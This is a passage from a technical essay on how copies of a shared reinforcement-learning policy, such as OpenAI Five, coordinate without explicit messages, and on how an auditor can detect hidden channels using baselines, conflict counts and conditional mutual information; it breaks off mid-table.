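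A channel may go unused. Berner and colleagues added the pool so that each copy could respond to its teammates' differing inputs "if needed". They did not remove those inputs to see what changed, and they suggest that the inputs may not be needed. In that case the pool may have carried nothing important. We can't tell from the architecture alone, but one could find out by altering the pooled values during play.

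Like the pool, hand-written code outside the individual copies affects how the team plays. It buys the heroes' items, for example. Each copy's LSTM is also used to predict how its hero will rank within the team in total resources, and the code uses this prediction to decide which heroes buy items for the whole team, such as wards, which reveal parts of the map. Every copy then receives a list of the items each hero carries. Through this narrow route, information in one copy's memory can reach the others without passing through the pool or an action the policy chose. An audit of a team should therefore cover the code around the networks as well.

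### When OpenAI added the pool

OpenAI wrote the 2018 statement about an earlier version, so the pool does not make it false. The announcement describes the system as of 6 June 2018. Two network diagrams from OpenAI (2018) are dated 6 June and 6 August. The table compares them with the final version.

| | 6 June 2018 | 6 August 2018 | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units in each LSTM | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
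| Distances to each unit start from | All heroes | The copy's own hero | The copy's own hero |
| Maximum across the five copies | None | 512 of 2,048 values | First quarter of the vector |

The June diagram has no pooling across players, which agrees with the announcement. The pool had appeared by August, along with a change in the inputs that may explain it. In June, each copy received the distances from every hero to every unit, but by August it received only those from its own hero. A pool would have let it recover some of what the other copies received.

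Two accounts of the training don't match well enough to show whether OpenAI added the pool before or after the 25 June announcement. Berner and colleagues list all the successful changes to the network during the main training run, which started on 30 June 2018, and the addition of the pool is not among them. If the list is complete, the pool was there from the first day of that run, so OpenAI must have added it between 6 and 30 June. The size of the LSTM fits this, since the main run started with the 2,048 units shown in the August diagram. But OpenAI (2018), the post that released that diagram, dates the start of training to 9 June and counts six major revisions up to August.

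Someone auditing a different team also needs to know which version a description refers to. A statement that was true of the June version of OpenAI Five could easily be false of the team that played the world champions ten months later.

### What the copies see of each other's actions

Even without the pool, each copy receives a lot of information about what its teammates have just done. Irpan, who writes about reinforcement learning, had expected the agents to need some communication, such as a record of the others' actions at each step. The June 2018 version had no such record, but Irpan then realised that the agents could probably reconstruct it, because teammates are always within the team's vision. If a hero's position has changed, the hero moved. If a hero has lost mana, the resource that spells use up, and one of its spells has just become unavailable, it cast that spell.

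Some inputs in the final version are more direct. For example, when a hero starts to teleport, its teammates' copies receive the coordinates of its destination. If the hero's copy picks the destination by a random draw and a teammate follows to help, that copy has communicated its draw, just as a copy in the ball game does when it picks "run" at random and its teammate holds back.

The software delays a copy's response to a new event by 167 to 267 milliseconds. If two heroes cast spells less than 167 milliseconds apart, neither can be reacting to the other's visible spell. They may both be reacting to the same enemy, or continuing something that earlier events started. Precise timing is therefore better evidence of a common cause than a slower response would be, even though it looks to a spectator like the work of a team in constant contact.

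### Team spirit

OpenAI's announcement named one number, which it called team spirit, as the control on teamwork. It determines how much of each hero's reward depends on the rest of the team. If hero i earns an individual reward ρᵢ, and ρ̄ is the average over the five heroes, the training algorithm gives hero i the reward

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

where τ is team spirit. At τ = 0 each hero receives only what it earned, and at τ = 1 all five receive the average.

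Suppose a hero dies to save a teammate, who goes on to collect 500 gold. In the reward scheme of Berner and colleagues, a death costs 1 and each unit of gold earns 0.006, so the individual rewards are −1 for the first hero, 3 for the teammate and 0 for the others. The average is 0.4. Leaving aside further adjustments, such as the subtraction of the enemy team's average reward, the hero that died receives:

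- at τ = 0, a reward of −1
- at τ = 0.3, a reward of 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0.4 = −0.58
- at τ = 1, a reward of 0.4.

The sacrifice increases the sacrificing hero's own reward only when τ exceeds about 0.71. Below that, training discourages the sacrifice even though the team as a whole gains.

In small training runs with different values of τ, Berner and colleagues found that a low value was best at first. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating on which random play scores 0 and the version that beat the world champions scored 254. The run with τ = 0 learned fastest up to a rating of about 125, and the run with τ = 0.5 was ahead between 150 and 175. Their explanation is that a beginner learns basic skills more easily when its reward depends on its own actions, since a shared reward also rises and falls with what the other four do. They expected τ = 1 to be best later in training, but these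 runs were too short to test that. In the main run, they raised τ from 0.3 to 1.

The ablation measured how fast the agents became good at the game, which doesn't isolate how well they coordinated. A second full training run, called Rerun, raised τ only to 0.8 and still won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. This shows that a team can become extremely strong without sharing its reward completely. It doesn't show that less team spirit is better, because Rerun also differed in other ways, most importantly by training in the final version of the game from the beginning.

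Team spirit, by sharing reward, can make it worthwhile for a copy to help a teammate, including by informing it if there is some way to do so. The shared reward isn't itself a channel, because no copy receives rᵢ as an input, so none can learn anything about a teammate from it during a game. Auditors should therefore treat a shared reward as a reason to look harder at the pool and at visible actions.

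For a short period, the copies did receive τ itself as an input, and the software drew its value at random from four options for each game. The value stayed the same for the whole game and carried no information about any of the copies, so this was shared randomness and not a channel either.

### What the match results can and cannot settle

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. Later that month, it played 7,257 games against members of the public over four days and won 99.4% of them. That figure counts as wins the 3,140 games that the human side abandoned. Without them, it won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%. The games used a restricted version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes.

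These results are strong evidence that the team was very good, but they don't show how it coordinated. Its members had other advantages, such as receiving everything visible on the map at once, while a human has to click around to find it. In August 2018, the team lost two games to professionals at a tournament called The International. The pool was already in the diagram that OpenAI had released earlier that month, so it was evidently not enough to win those games. OpenAI attributed the team's improvement since then to eight times more training compute.

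The pool also wasn't necessary for impressive teamwork. The June version, whose diagram has no pool, decisively beat several amateur teams. The professional commentator Blitz, who had played against it, said it felt like "five selfless players". This is one person's impression, and teamwork against professionals may be harder, but it suggests that spectators can't tell from the play whether a team has a channel.

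Games with human teammates are somewhat more informative, since a human does not run the shared policy. The World Economic Forum reported that cooperation continued when a person replaced one of the algorithms, and OpenAI found in 2019 that the copies could play alongside people although they had trained only with each other. So at least some of their cooperation survives when a teammate follows a different rule. How much is unclear. OpenAI called the ability rudimentary, and a team member said in the Reddit session that they had not fully researched how the copies behave in such games. It is also unclear whether a copy kept processing the inputs for the human's hero, and contributing to the pooled maximum, without controlling the hero.

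Playing more ordinary games would not help much to explain how the agents coordinate. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), from the Chinese company Tencent, describes a system for a similar game, Honor of Kings, in which one model with shared parameters also controls all the heroes. It won 97.7% of 642,047 games against highly ranked players. That many games give a very precise win rate, but a team could reach that rate by following a plan that all its members learned in training, by watching each other, or by passing values between networks.

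## Working out what copies can do without messages

A plan learned in training can explain fluent teamwork even in a game like Dota 2, where nobody could list every situation in advance, because a policy gives an action for any input. If all the copies see the same things, such a plan can let them play as well as any team could, with or without messages. The proof is short, and an auditor can check each of its assumptions.

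### Matching a central controller

Imagine a central controller that sees the full state and moves all the agents itself, as AlphaStar does with its units. At each step it picks a joint action, which is a list with one action for each agent. A team of copies can do without the controller if four conditions hold:

- every copy receives the full state s
- the agents share one reward
- each copy has an identity label, which determines its place in the list
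- the copies have a common rule for choosing among equally good joint actions.

The argument has five steps.

1. Because the reward is common, a joint action a has a single value for the whole team, Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]. Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and V(s′) is the most the team can expect to earn from there on.
2. All copies receive the same s and have the same parameters, so each can compute the same values and the same list of best joint actions.
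3. If several joint actions are equally good, the common rule picks the same one, a*, for every copy.
4. The copy with label i performs the i-th action in a*.
5. These actions together make up a*, which the controller would also have picked under the same rule. The next state therefore has the same probabilities as under the controller, and the argument repeats from there until the game ends.

The copies earn exactly what the controller would. No team can earn more, because the controller could directly choose any actions a team could arrive at by exchanging messages. So messages can't improve the team's play in this setting, even if sending them carries no penalty.

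Suppose the ball is at 5 and the copies are at 4 and 6. Either copy could fetch the ball while the other makes room, and both plans are equally good. If a common rule gives the ball to the lowest-numbered agent, copy 1 fetches it and copy 2 makes room. Without a common rule, each copy might follow the plan in which it fetches the ball, and both would run for it. Without labels, both copies could compute that copy 1 should fetch the ball, but neither could tell whether it was copy 1.

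A label can be something other than a number, such as the input that identifies each copy's hero in OpenAI Five. A position also works if the rule is "the player further left fetches" and each copy's input shows which position is its own.

The proof shows what copies could do, but a trained network may fall short of it, partly because networks estimate values imperfectly. Copies have an advantage over agents that learned separately because they make the same errors. If the network overrates a joint action, every copy overrates it and they carry out the mistake together. But their errors are guaranteed to match only if the copies receive the state in the same form. In the ball game, the inputs were [4, 6, 5] and [6, 4, 5], each with the copy's own position first, and a network may judge the same situation differently from these two viewpoints. If it slightly exaggerates the teammate's distance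 from the ball, both copies will run.

Random choice can also disrupt coordination. Many trained policies sample each action from a probability distribution, and copies usually sample independently. If each of five copies takes its planned action 95% of the time, all five do so together only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). A controller that sampled all five actions jointly wouldn't have this problem.

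### Choosing among equally good plans

The common rule in step 3 is a convention. *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (Boutilier, 2013) studies how agents can acquire one. In its main example, two agents each go left or right, and both get a reward of 1 if they end up in the same place, whichever side it is, and 0 otherwise. If each agent tosses a coin, they meet half the time, so their average reward is half of what it could be. Neither agent can improve this alone, because left and right do equally well with a teammate that tosses a coin.

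Boutilier sorts the remedies into communication, convention and learning. A convention, such as driving on the right, removes some joint actions from consideration. For longer games, he splits the problem into one small game for each state, with payoffs that include the value of what comes later. Agents that coordinate in each small game carry out an optimal policy for the whole game. The convention therefore doesn't have to cover entire strategies, and Boutilier notes that a designer can impose it, or agents can learn it, one state at a time.

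With his simplest learning method, two agents can form a convention where none existed. Each agent counts how often the other has gone left and right, starting at 1 and 1, and goes wherever the other seems more likely to go. In the first round the counts are equal, so both toss a coin. If both go left, both then expect left and go left forever. If A goes left and B goes right, A expects B to go right again and B expects A to go left again, so they swap sides and fail to match a second time. The counts are then equal again, so both toss again. After ten tosses each, the probability that they still have no convention is 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

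Under the definition adopted earlier, these agents communicate while they are settling on a side, because the result of one agent's private toss changes what the other does next. Once they have settled, they stop tossing and have nothing left to pass on. Copies of a trained policy start out already settled, with one convention in their shared parameters. Another training run might have produced the convention of choosing the other side, but this matters only if agents from the two runs have to play together.

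### What messages are worth

Pynadath and Tambe proved that communication makes no difference to performance when every agent sees the whole state, yet Boutilier offers it as a remedy for such agents. The two are consistent because they address different problems. Pynadath and Tambe look for the best set of policies, chosen together, so the choice between left and right is made before play begins. Boutilier's agents each choose for themselves, and one message ("I'll go left") would save them from having to learn to coordinate. Pynadath and Tambe's result applies to copies, since training produced a single policy for all of them.

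Pynadath and Tambe distinguish four levels of observation. The table shows how hard it is to find the best policies at each level in a game with a limited number of steps.

| What the agents observe | Without messages | With free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's observation reveals the state | P-complete | P-complete |
| Only the combined observations reveal the state | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
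| Even the combined observations may not reveal the state | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| The agents observe nothing | NP-complete | NP-complete |

An algorithm can solve a P-complete problem in time polynomial in the problem's size. Bernstein and colleagues found that the general problem is NEXP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in nondeterministic exponential time.

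A message about the game helps only if the sender has observed something the receiver has not. Messages therefore make no difference in the first row, where every agent already has the full state, or in the last, where all the agents are equally ignorant. In the second row, the agents together observe the full state, but each may see only part of it, as when one robot sees the left half of a field and its teammate sees the right half. Planning without messages is then as hard as in the general case.

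The table is limited for our purposes because "without messages" excludes only dedicated messages. Pynadath and Tambe acknowledge that ordinary actions may still carry signals to teammates, so a team in the middle two rows might communicate even without a message channel.

They also examine a rule from a theory of teamwork called joint intentions, under which an agent that discovers that the team has reached its goal must make sure the others know. STEAM, a system based on this theory, sends a message if

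p · (cost of confusion) > (cost of the message)

where p is the probability that some agents notice the success and others don't. If confusion costs 10 and a message costs 1, the message is worth sending when p exceeds 0.1. When every agent sees the full state, p is zero and no message is worth its cost. Everyone notices the success at the same moment, and everyone can be sure that the others have noticed too.

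### Coordinating from a shared partial view

The argument about the central controller survives fog, as long as the fog hides the same things from every copy. Suppose that at each step all the copies receive the same observation ω, and that they all know which actions the team has taken. An agent "knows" something here if its inputs, memory and parameters determine it. The copies then have the same history, from which each can compute the same probabilities for whatever the fog hides. Let B(s) be the probability of state s before the team takes joint action a. After observation ω arrives, the new probability of state s′ is

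B′(s′) ∝ P(ω | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) B(s)

The sum gives the probability of each state the game could have moved to, and the first factor gives more weight to states that fit the new observation. All copies start from the same B and use the same a and ω, so they end with the same B′. The five steps then hold with B in place of s. The copies match a controller that has the same incomplete view of the game, and messages about the game still can't help them, because no copy knows anything about it that the others don't.

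The copies need to know the past actions because the same observation can mean different things after different actions. Suppose the ball rolls into the fog at position 5, moving right by one unit per step. Both copies place it at 6 one step later. If copy 2 kicks it inside the fog and copy 1 doesn't know, copy 1 will still place it at 6, and the two will plan for different ball positions.

Copies don't always need to watch each other to know what the team has done. In *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning*, Schroeder de Witt, Foerster and colleagues (2018) point out that if a group's policy is deterministic and depends only on the common history, every member can compute everyone's actions. The same is true of a random policy if the agents' random-number generators share a seed, the starting value that determines all later output. But if each copy draws its random numbers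 privately, as in OpenAI Five, its teammates have to see the results or receive them another way.

### Common knowledge

Some plans work only if each agent has the information the plan depends on and can tell whether the others have it too. Suppose both copies see an opponent at 9, but the copy at 6 can't tell whether its teammate has seen the opponent. Kicking the ball left may be good only if the teammate is also reacting to the opponent, so the copy at 6 can't safely act on what it sees. The teammate has the same problem if it can't tell what the copy at 6 has seen.

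This difficulty disappears if the opponent's position is common knowledge, meaning that all the agents know it, all know that all know it, and so on. Copies don't have to compute this endless series. Each can safely act on an input if every copy receives it and the policy treats it as something that every copy receives. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues observe that agents can also make their policy parameters common knowledge by exchanging them during training, but for copies the parameters are common knowledge automatically.

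Common knowledge can exist between some members of a team and not others. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues give the example of agents that see everything within a certain distance and know how far their teammates can see. If A and B see each other, each can work out which objects they both see, and they can base a joint plan on those objects. If C sees A and B but they don't see C, C has no common knowledge with them. C may be able to predict their plan, but A and B can't make a plan that relies on C.

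The MACKRL algorithm uses common knowledge to coordinate teams in StarCraft combat. One policy divides the team into pairs, and a second either picks a joint action for each pair or lets the two agents choose separately. Each agent computes the decisions that affect it from common knowledge and a shared random seed, so partners reach the same joint action without exchanging messages. MACKRL outperformed COMA and QMIX, two leading methods at the time in which each agent chooses its action separately.

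Schroeder de Witt and colleagues stress that this kind of coordination is simultaneous. Agents with common knowledge can choose actions that fit together on the first step, while agents that have to watch each other's actions typically need several steps to do so.

Even slight noise destroys true common knowledge. Suppose the copies are at 4 and 6, the ball is at 5.1, and the nearer copy should fetch it. The copy at 6 reads the position correctly and runs. The copy at 4 reads 4.95, concludes that it is nearer, and runs as well. Each copy's reading is private information, and a message could have prevented the collision. In a noisy version of a simple matrix game, MACKRL's performance fell gradually as the noise increased, so observations that nearly agree can still help copies coordinate a great deal. But an auditor shouldn't treat two nearly identical inputs as one shared observation without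 checking how the policy behaves near the thresholds where its action changes.

### The XOR game without labels

Without labels to tell them apart, copies can fail even at the XOR game, in which two agents score 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match. The game has no hidden information, and both (0, 1) and (1, 0) are perfect joint actions. Even if the copies shared a convention of choosing (0, 1), neither could tell which of them should play 0.

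Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, derive the best that such copies can do. Since the copies have the same policy and the same input, both play 0 with the same probability, α. Their draws are independent, so the probability that they differ is

α(1 − α) + (1 − α)α = 2α(1 − α) = ½ − 2(α − ½)²

The last term is never negative, so the result is at most 0.5, which the copies reach by tossing fair coins.

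The limit gets much worse with more agents. Suppose three copies choose among three actions and score only if all three actions differ. If the policy plays the actions with probabilities p, q and r, there are 3! = 6 ways for the copies to cover all three, each with probability pqr. The product is largest when all three probabilities are 1/3, which gives

3!/3³ = 6/27 ≈ 0.22

With five copies and five actions, the limit 5!/5⁵ is below 0.04.

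### Telling the agents apart before play

Giving each copy an identity label solves the game. The policy "play 0 if your label is 1, and play 1 if your label is 2" scores 1 every time. Neither copy needs to know what the other has done, because their labels differed before the game began. Terry and colleagues prove that such a policy exists for any number of agents.

Two agents with separate policies can also learn to play different actions. If agent 1 plays 0 with probability α and agent 2 does so with probability β, their expected score is α(1 − β) + β(1 − α), which equals 1 when one probability is 1 and the other is 0. Training can find this solution by following the slope of the score, which is 1 − 2β for α and 1 − 2α for β. If training starts at α = 0.6 and β = 0.5, β begins to fall, which makes α rise, which makes β fall faster, until the agents always play different actions. A small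 accidental difference between the agents is enough to start this process. Copies without labels share one probability, so no such difference can develop between them.

Fu and colleagues also tested the options in a longer game called Bridge. Two agents have to swap ends of a bridge that is too narrow for both, so one must step aside. At each step, they lose points in proportion to their distance from their goals. Copies without labels scored −0.64, while labelled copies and separate policies both scored −0.48, the best possible result.

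Labels improved the copies' win rate on nine of ten StarCraft maps. On a map with five marines against six, labelled copies won 89% of games and unlabelled copies won 35%. Agents in StarCraft rarely have identical inputs, so the unlabelled copies could have used those differences to tell themselves apart, and the label probably made it easier to learn a division of roles. Separate policies did worse than labelled copies on every map, which Fu and colleagues attribute to model size, since each additional network adds parameters and gets less data.

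### What a shared coin adds

Copies without labels can't solve the XOR game by reading a shared random value. The value can correlate their actions, but it doesn't distinguish one copy from another. Suppose a public coin shows k, which is 0 or 1, and each copy plays 0 with probability αₖ. The copies see the same k, so they still have the same policy and the same input. For either value of k they succeed with probability 2αₖ(1 − αₖ), which is at most 0.5, so the average over the coin is also at most 0.5. The same limit applies to a longer string of public random numbers.

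With labels, the coin becomes useful. Suppose agent 1 plays k and agent 2 plays 1 − k. They always succeed, and they use (0, 1) and (1, 0) equally often. The labels alone were enough for success, but the coin adds variety, which can help against an opponent trying to predict the team.

Lee, Na and colleagues (2026) explain the effect of the coin in general terms in *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation*. They train a central model to imitate good joint behaviour from recorded games, then train separate policies to imitate the model. If the recordings contain (0, 1) and (1, 0) equally often, each policy learns to play each action half the time. The policies choose independently, so they also produce (0, 0) and (1, 1) and succeed only half the time. The probability of each joint outcome is the product of the individual probabilities, and no choice of individual probabilities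 can give (0, 1) and (1, 0) a probability of one half each.

A shared signal k changes the formula to

π(a₁, a₂ | o₁, o₂) = Σₖ P(k) · π₁(a₁ | o₁, k) · π₂(a₂ | o₂, k)

For each value of k the agents act independently, but summing over k gives a mixture of products, which can represent far more than any single product. If k = 0 selects (0, 1) and k = 1 selects (1, 0), the mixture reproduces the recorded behaviour exactly. In the XOR experiment of Lee and colleagues, the separate policies spread over all four pairs of actions without the signal and concentrated on the two good pairs with it. Each agent responds differently to k, so the construction assumes that the agents already differ, as labelled copies do.

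Does a team that uses k communicate? Lee and colleagues say that the agents exchange no observations, actions or messages, but they also write that the method requires a "public coordination channel". Both descriptions are reasonable, and the answer depends on where k comes from. In their algorithm, all the agents reconstruct k from a public seed, so it carries nothing about any of them and is just another common cause. If agent 1 drew k privately and sent it to agent 2, the actions would be exactly the same, but agent 1's private information would now be changing agent 2's behaviour. An auditor therefore has to trace the random value back to its source. (Shared randomness can also mislead measurements of how much agents influence each other.)

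### Exchanging random numbers

Copies without labels can still solve the XOR game if each draws a random number and sends it to the other. The copy with the higher number plays 0 and the other plays 1. Patil and colleagues trace the idea to two results in computer science. Angluin proved in 1980 that identical, anonymous processors can't break a symmetry deterministically, and Case and colleagues showed in 2005 that sharing random bits overcomes this limit in coordination games. The players share bits by each sending their own to the others, so these results don't conflict with the failure of the public coin.

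The only danger is a tie. If each of n copies draws a string of b random bits, the probability that all the strings differ is

(1 − 1/2ᵇ) · (1 − 2/2ᵇ) · … · (1 − (n − 1)/2ᵇ)

For two copies and ten bits, this is 1023/1024. Patil and colleagues prove that this is also the probability of solving the game, but they count every tie as a failure. Two copies that tie could still toss private coins and succeed half the time, so the highest success probability is actually 1 − 1/2ᵇ⁺¹. The correction is small when b is large. At b = 0, the corrected formula gives the familiar 0.5 for copies that exchange nothing.

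Patil and colleagues built the exchange into a network design called Diamond Attention. Attention computes a weighted average of information about several things, here the agent's teammates and the tasks. At each step, every agent draws a number between 0 and 1, broadcasts it, and gives zero weight to teammates with lower numbers than its own. The agent with the highest number therefore considers only the tasks, while the agent with the lowest also considers all its teammates. As a result, the copies compute different things even though their parameters are identical.

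In the XOR game, Diamond Attention succeeded every time. Six other methods for training teams succeeded 50% of the time when they sampled their actions and never when they took the most probable one. With three agents and three actions, Diamond Attention again scored 1.0, while the other six scored 0.22, exactly the limits derived above for unlabelled copies. Labels would have let those six methods reach 1.0 too, so the experiment doesn't show that exchanged numbers are better than labels. Two versions of Diamond Attention, one without the ranking and one with ordinary random noise in its place, dropped to the limits for unlabelled copies. This is good evidence that the exchanged ranking made the difference, since private noise only lets each copy randomize independently.

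After training with two agents and three actions, the method scored zero with three agents. With five agents and five actions it failed to learn, probably because random play almost never earns a reward to learn from. In a food-collecting game, removing the ranking made little difference, because the agents' positions already made them different.

Patil and colleagues write that the agents take on distinct roles "without explicit communication". This seems to conflict with their own account, in which every agent shares its number "via a single broadcast round". The broadcast meets the earlier definition of a message channel. It also counts as communication under the definition based on private information, because changing agent 1's number from 0.2 to 0.8 changes agent 2's action from 0 to 1 if agent 2 has drawn 0.5.

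In the XOR game there is nothing to observe, and a copy lacks only the knowledge of which of the two roles to take. The broadcast supplies it, much as the message "I'll take the first one" would. This weakens one defence of the claim, which is that the numbers contain nothing about the game, no agent reports what it has seen, and no agent had to learn a code.

Replacing the broadcast with a public seed wouldn't remove the problem. If both copies computed the list (0.7, 0.3) from the seed, each would still have to know which number was its own, which would amount to a label. Patil and colleagues list the broadcast among the method's limitations. It is easy to overlook in a simulation, where the software writes every agent's numbers into every agent's observations, but physical robots would have to transmit them.

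### Acting in turn

Agents can also avoid a clash by choosing one after another. In the XOR game, the first agent picks either action and the second picks the other:

π(a₁, a₂) = π₁(a₁) · π₂(a₂ | a₁)

Fu and colleagues call such a policy auto-regressive, and they acknowledge that it assumes a perfect communication channel for actions. The agents choose within a single step of the game, so the second can't observe the first one's move before choosing. The Multi-Agent Transformer works this way, and it too scored 1.0 in the experiments of Patil and colleagues. It also needs a fixed order, which in practice is a set of labels.

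Acting in turn gives a team more variety. In a game with four agents and four actions, 24 of the 256 joint actions earn a reward. Separate policies always settled on one of the 24, while the auto-regressive policy learned to use them all. In StarCraft, the auto-regressive policy also learned tactics that Fu and colleagues never saw from policies that act independently. On one map, two marines stood still and fired alternately at an approaching enemy, which kept turning from one to the other until it died.

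Labelled copies could have the same variety in the four-agent game without transmitting anything, if they used a public random value with 24 equally likely outcomes to choose a solution. They could also act on each other's choices, as the second marine does, by computing those choices from the common history. One agent has to send its action to the next only when that action depends on something the next agent doesn't have, such as a private draw or an enemy that only the first can see.

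## Measuring how far the agents coordinate

An auditor who can't experiment on a team may still have a record of each agent's inputs and actions and the team's reward from its games. From this record, the auditor can tell how well the agents' actions fit together, and sometimes whether a shared observation explains the fit.

### Comparing the team's return with two baselines

The simplest measure is the team's return, which is its total reward over a game. We can't judge coordination from the return alone, because good players can earn a lot while taking no notice of each other. It helps to compare the team with agents that ignore each other and with a central controller that picks everyone's actions. If J is the average return, the team's share of the possible gain is

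(J_team − J_ignore) / (J_central − J_ignore)

Suppose the two copies in the ball game average 8 points, while agents that ignore each other average 5 and a controller averages 9. The copies then achieve 3 of the 4 points that could be gained, or three quarters of the possible gain.

Building agents that ignore each other is harder than it looks. We could train one player alone and put two copies of it on the field, where both would run for every ball. Or we could train two labelled copies together but leave each one's position out of the other's inputs. Those copies could still learn a convention, such as copy 1 taking every ball on the left. Comparing a team with the players trained alone measures everything it gained by training together, while comparing it with the copies that couldn't see each other measures only what the team gains from seeing each other. An auditor should report both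 comparisons if possible.

Independent learners, a common comparison in papers, are not a substitute. For example, *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) tests two kinds of independent learner on a task-allocation game called STAT. These agents update their policies separately, but every agent in STAT sees the full state, including what its teammates are doing.

In theory no team can beat the best central controller, but a trained controller may be far from the best. With three agents and twelve tasks, the controller of Cardei and colleagues had an average return of 504, while agents that chose separately after training with the MAPPO method averaged 513. The controller also had to rate every joint action. Each agent has 15 possible actions in this version of the game, so there are 15³ = 3,375 joint actions for three agents and 759,375 for five. Cardei and colleagues could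 run the controller only with three agents.

### Counting conflicts, idle agents and finished tasks

Two teams with the same return may coordinate very differently. Cardei and colleagues therefore count events in four categories: interference and redundancy, joint task completion, division of labour, and efficiency. Which events they count depends on the game. In STAT, agents choose tasks scattered over a grid, travel to them and carry them out. In a foraging game, some food is too heavy for one agent to collect. In a warehouse game, agents carry shelves through shared aisles.

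| Category | STAT | Foraging | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference and redundancy | Several agents choose the same task | Attempts to collect food with too little combined strength | Blocked moves |
| Joint task completion | Tasks finished per step | Food collected | Shelves delivered |
| Division of labour | Number of different tasks taken | How evenly agents take part, and with how many partners | How evenly agents share the deliveries |
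| Efficiency | Agents left idle after a conflict | Delay before agents that are strong enough collect the food | Steps per delivery, and time spent doing nothing |

When several agents in STAT choose the same task, the nearest one keeps it and the others lose a step. If five agents choose tasks 3, 3, 3, 7 and 7, there are two conflicts, because two tasks have more than one taker. Three agents are left idle, and only two different tasks get done. These counts should be divided by the number of times agents had a choice, or longer games will seem to have worse coordination.

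Teams with nearly the same return can still differ in these counts. Cardei and colleagues made 276 comparisons between pairs of training methods across nine versions of STAT. In 121 of them, the average returns were within 1% of each other, but in 38 of those 121, one team's agents were forced to be idle at least twice as often as the other's. In another experiment, penalizing conflicts during training cut the conflict rate by 4 to 22%, depending on the method, but changed the return from the tasks by less than 0.4%.

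No single count is enough, though, because agents that hardly do anything rarely get in each other's way. In one warehouse, four agents trained with MAPPO had only 0.16% of their forward moves blocked, against 2.3% for a team trained with another method, but they made 0.12 deliveries per game, compared with the other team's 2.7.

Agents can also conflict without lacking information about each other. The central controller in STAT picked all the actions, yet it caused between 0.08 and 0.12 conflicts per decision. It had no teammates to predict, so these conflicts were poor choices. When a team has no conflicts, the count doesn't show how it avoided them.

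### Searching for games that go wrong

A team's failures may be too rare to appear in a small sample of games. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, search for starting positions from which a team is likely to do badly. Their method, DisQ, uses Q-values, the networks' estimates of the future reward each action would bring, so it needs more than recorded play.

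Since the agents share a reward, their estimates of the total reward from the same position should be roughly equal. DisQ takes each agent's highest Q-value and adds up the differences between all pairs of agents. If two agents' highest Q-values are 100 and 20, the gap is 80. The method runs a game only if the gap at the start is larger than in about 90% of a small sample of starting positions.

The search for failures worked well in some games and poorly in others. Gross and colleagues count a run as a failure if its reward is in the lowest 5% of those from random starts. In one game, a speaker that can't move has to tell a listener where to go. For agents that shared one network, a genetic algorithm that repeatedly recombines the worst starting positions found so far raised the failure rate from 5% to 8%. Adding DisQ raised it to 18%. But when three agents with a shared network had to spread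 out over three landmarks, choosing random starts by their gap lowered the failure rate to 3.4%.

DisQ is less suitable for copies than for agents with separate networks. Copies compute their Q-values with the same parameters, so they can disagree only when their inputs differ. In the XOR game without labels, the gap between their Q-values is always zero, even if they always fail. In the landmark game with two copies, the gap was never large in 74% of failures. A low reward can also have causes other than bad coordination. These copies collided in 22% of failures and 16% of other games, so the search is better at finding games to inspect than at explaining what went wrong.

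### Mutual information and the common cause

None of these measures shows whether one agent's actions depend on another's. For this, researchers often use mutual information, the average amount that one variable reveals about another, in bits:

I(A₁; A₂) = Σ P(a₁, a₂) · log₂ [P(a₁, a₂) / (P(a₁) · P(a₂))]

The sum covers all pairs of actions. It is zero if the two agents' actions are statistically independent.

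Suppose both agents see the same fair bit S at each step. Agent 1 plays S and agent 2 plays 1 − S, so anyone who knows one action can predict the other perfectly. The pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) each occur half the time, and each agent plays 0 half the time. Each pair contributes ½ · log₂(½ / ¼) = ½ bit, so I(A₁; A₂) = 1 bit.

Conditional mutual information measures what dependence remains once we know something else. We calculate it separately for each value of S and take the average:

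I(A₁; A₂ | S) = Σₛ P(s) · I(A₁; A₂ | S = s)

When S is 0, agent 1 always plays 0 and agent 2 always plays 1. Neither action varies, so learning one gives no new information about the other. The same is true when S is 1. Therefore I(A₁; A₂ | S) = 0, and the shared observation explains all the dependence.

This matters because some researchers report only the unconditional value. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) uses it to judge whether rewards written by a language model lead to coordination. The paper divides the mutual information by the geometric mean of the two actions' entropies, where entropy measures how unpredictable a variable is. A fair bit has an entropy of 1 bit, so our two agents would score 1, the maximum, for what the paper calls "interdependent action selection", even if neither could detect the other.

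Mutual information can also be zero when agents coordinate perfectly. If agent 1 always plays 0 and agent 2 always plays 1, they win every round of the XOR game, but the mutual information between their actions is zero because neither action varies. An auditor who finds no mutual information should check the return before concluding that the agents don't coordinate.

### A coin that nobody recorded

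Now suppose the agents ignore S and follow a public coin K, which both can read but which isn't in the record. Agent 1 plays K and agent 2 plays 1 − K. Knowing S no longer helps to predict either action, so I(A₁; A₂ | S) = 1 bit. Neither agent informs the other, but the auditor finds a dependence that the recorded observation can't explain.

Real teams have used such coins. *Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Barde et al., 2019) describes an earlier method in which the agents use the same random seed to choose among several behaviours at the start of a game. If the record omits the seed, the agents' choices will seem to depend on each other directly.

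In a third version, agent 1 tosses K privately, plays it, and sends it to agent 2 before agent 2 acts. Agent 2 again plays 1 − K. The table compares the mutual information between the two actions, in bits, for these teams, the team that follows S, and the team with fixed actions.

| How the agents choose | Unconditional | Given S | Given S and K | Does agent 1 inform agent 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
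| Both follow the visible bit S | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Both follow the public coin K | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
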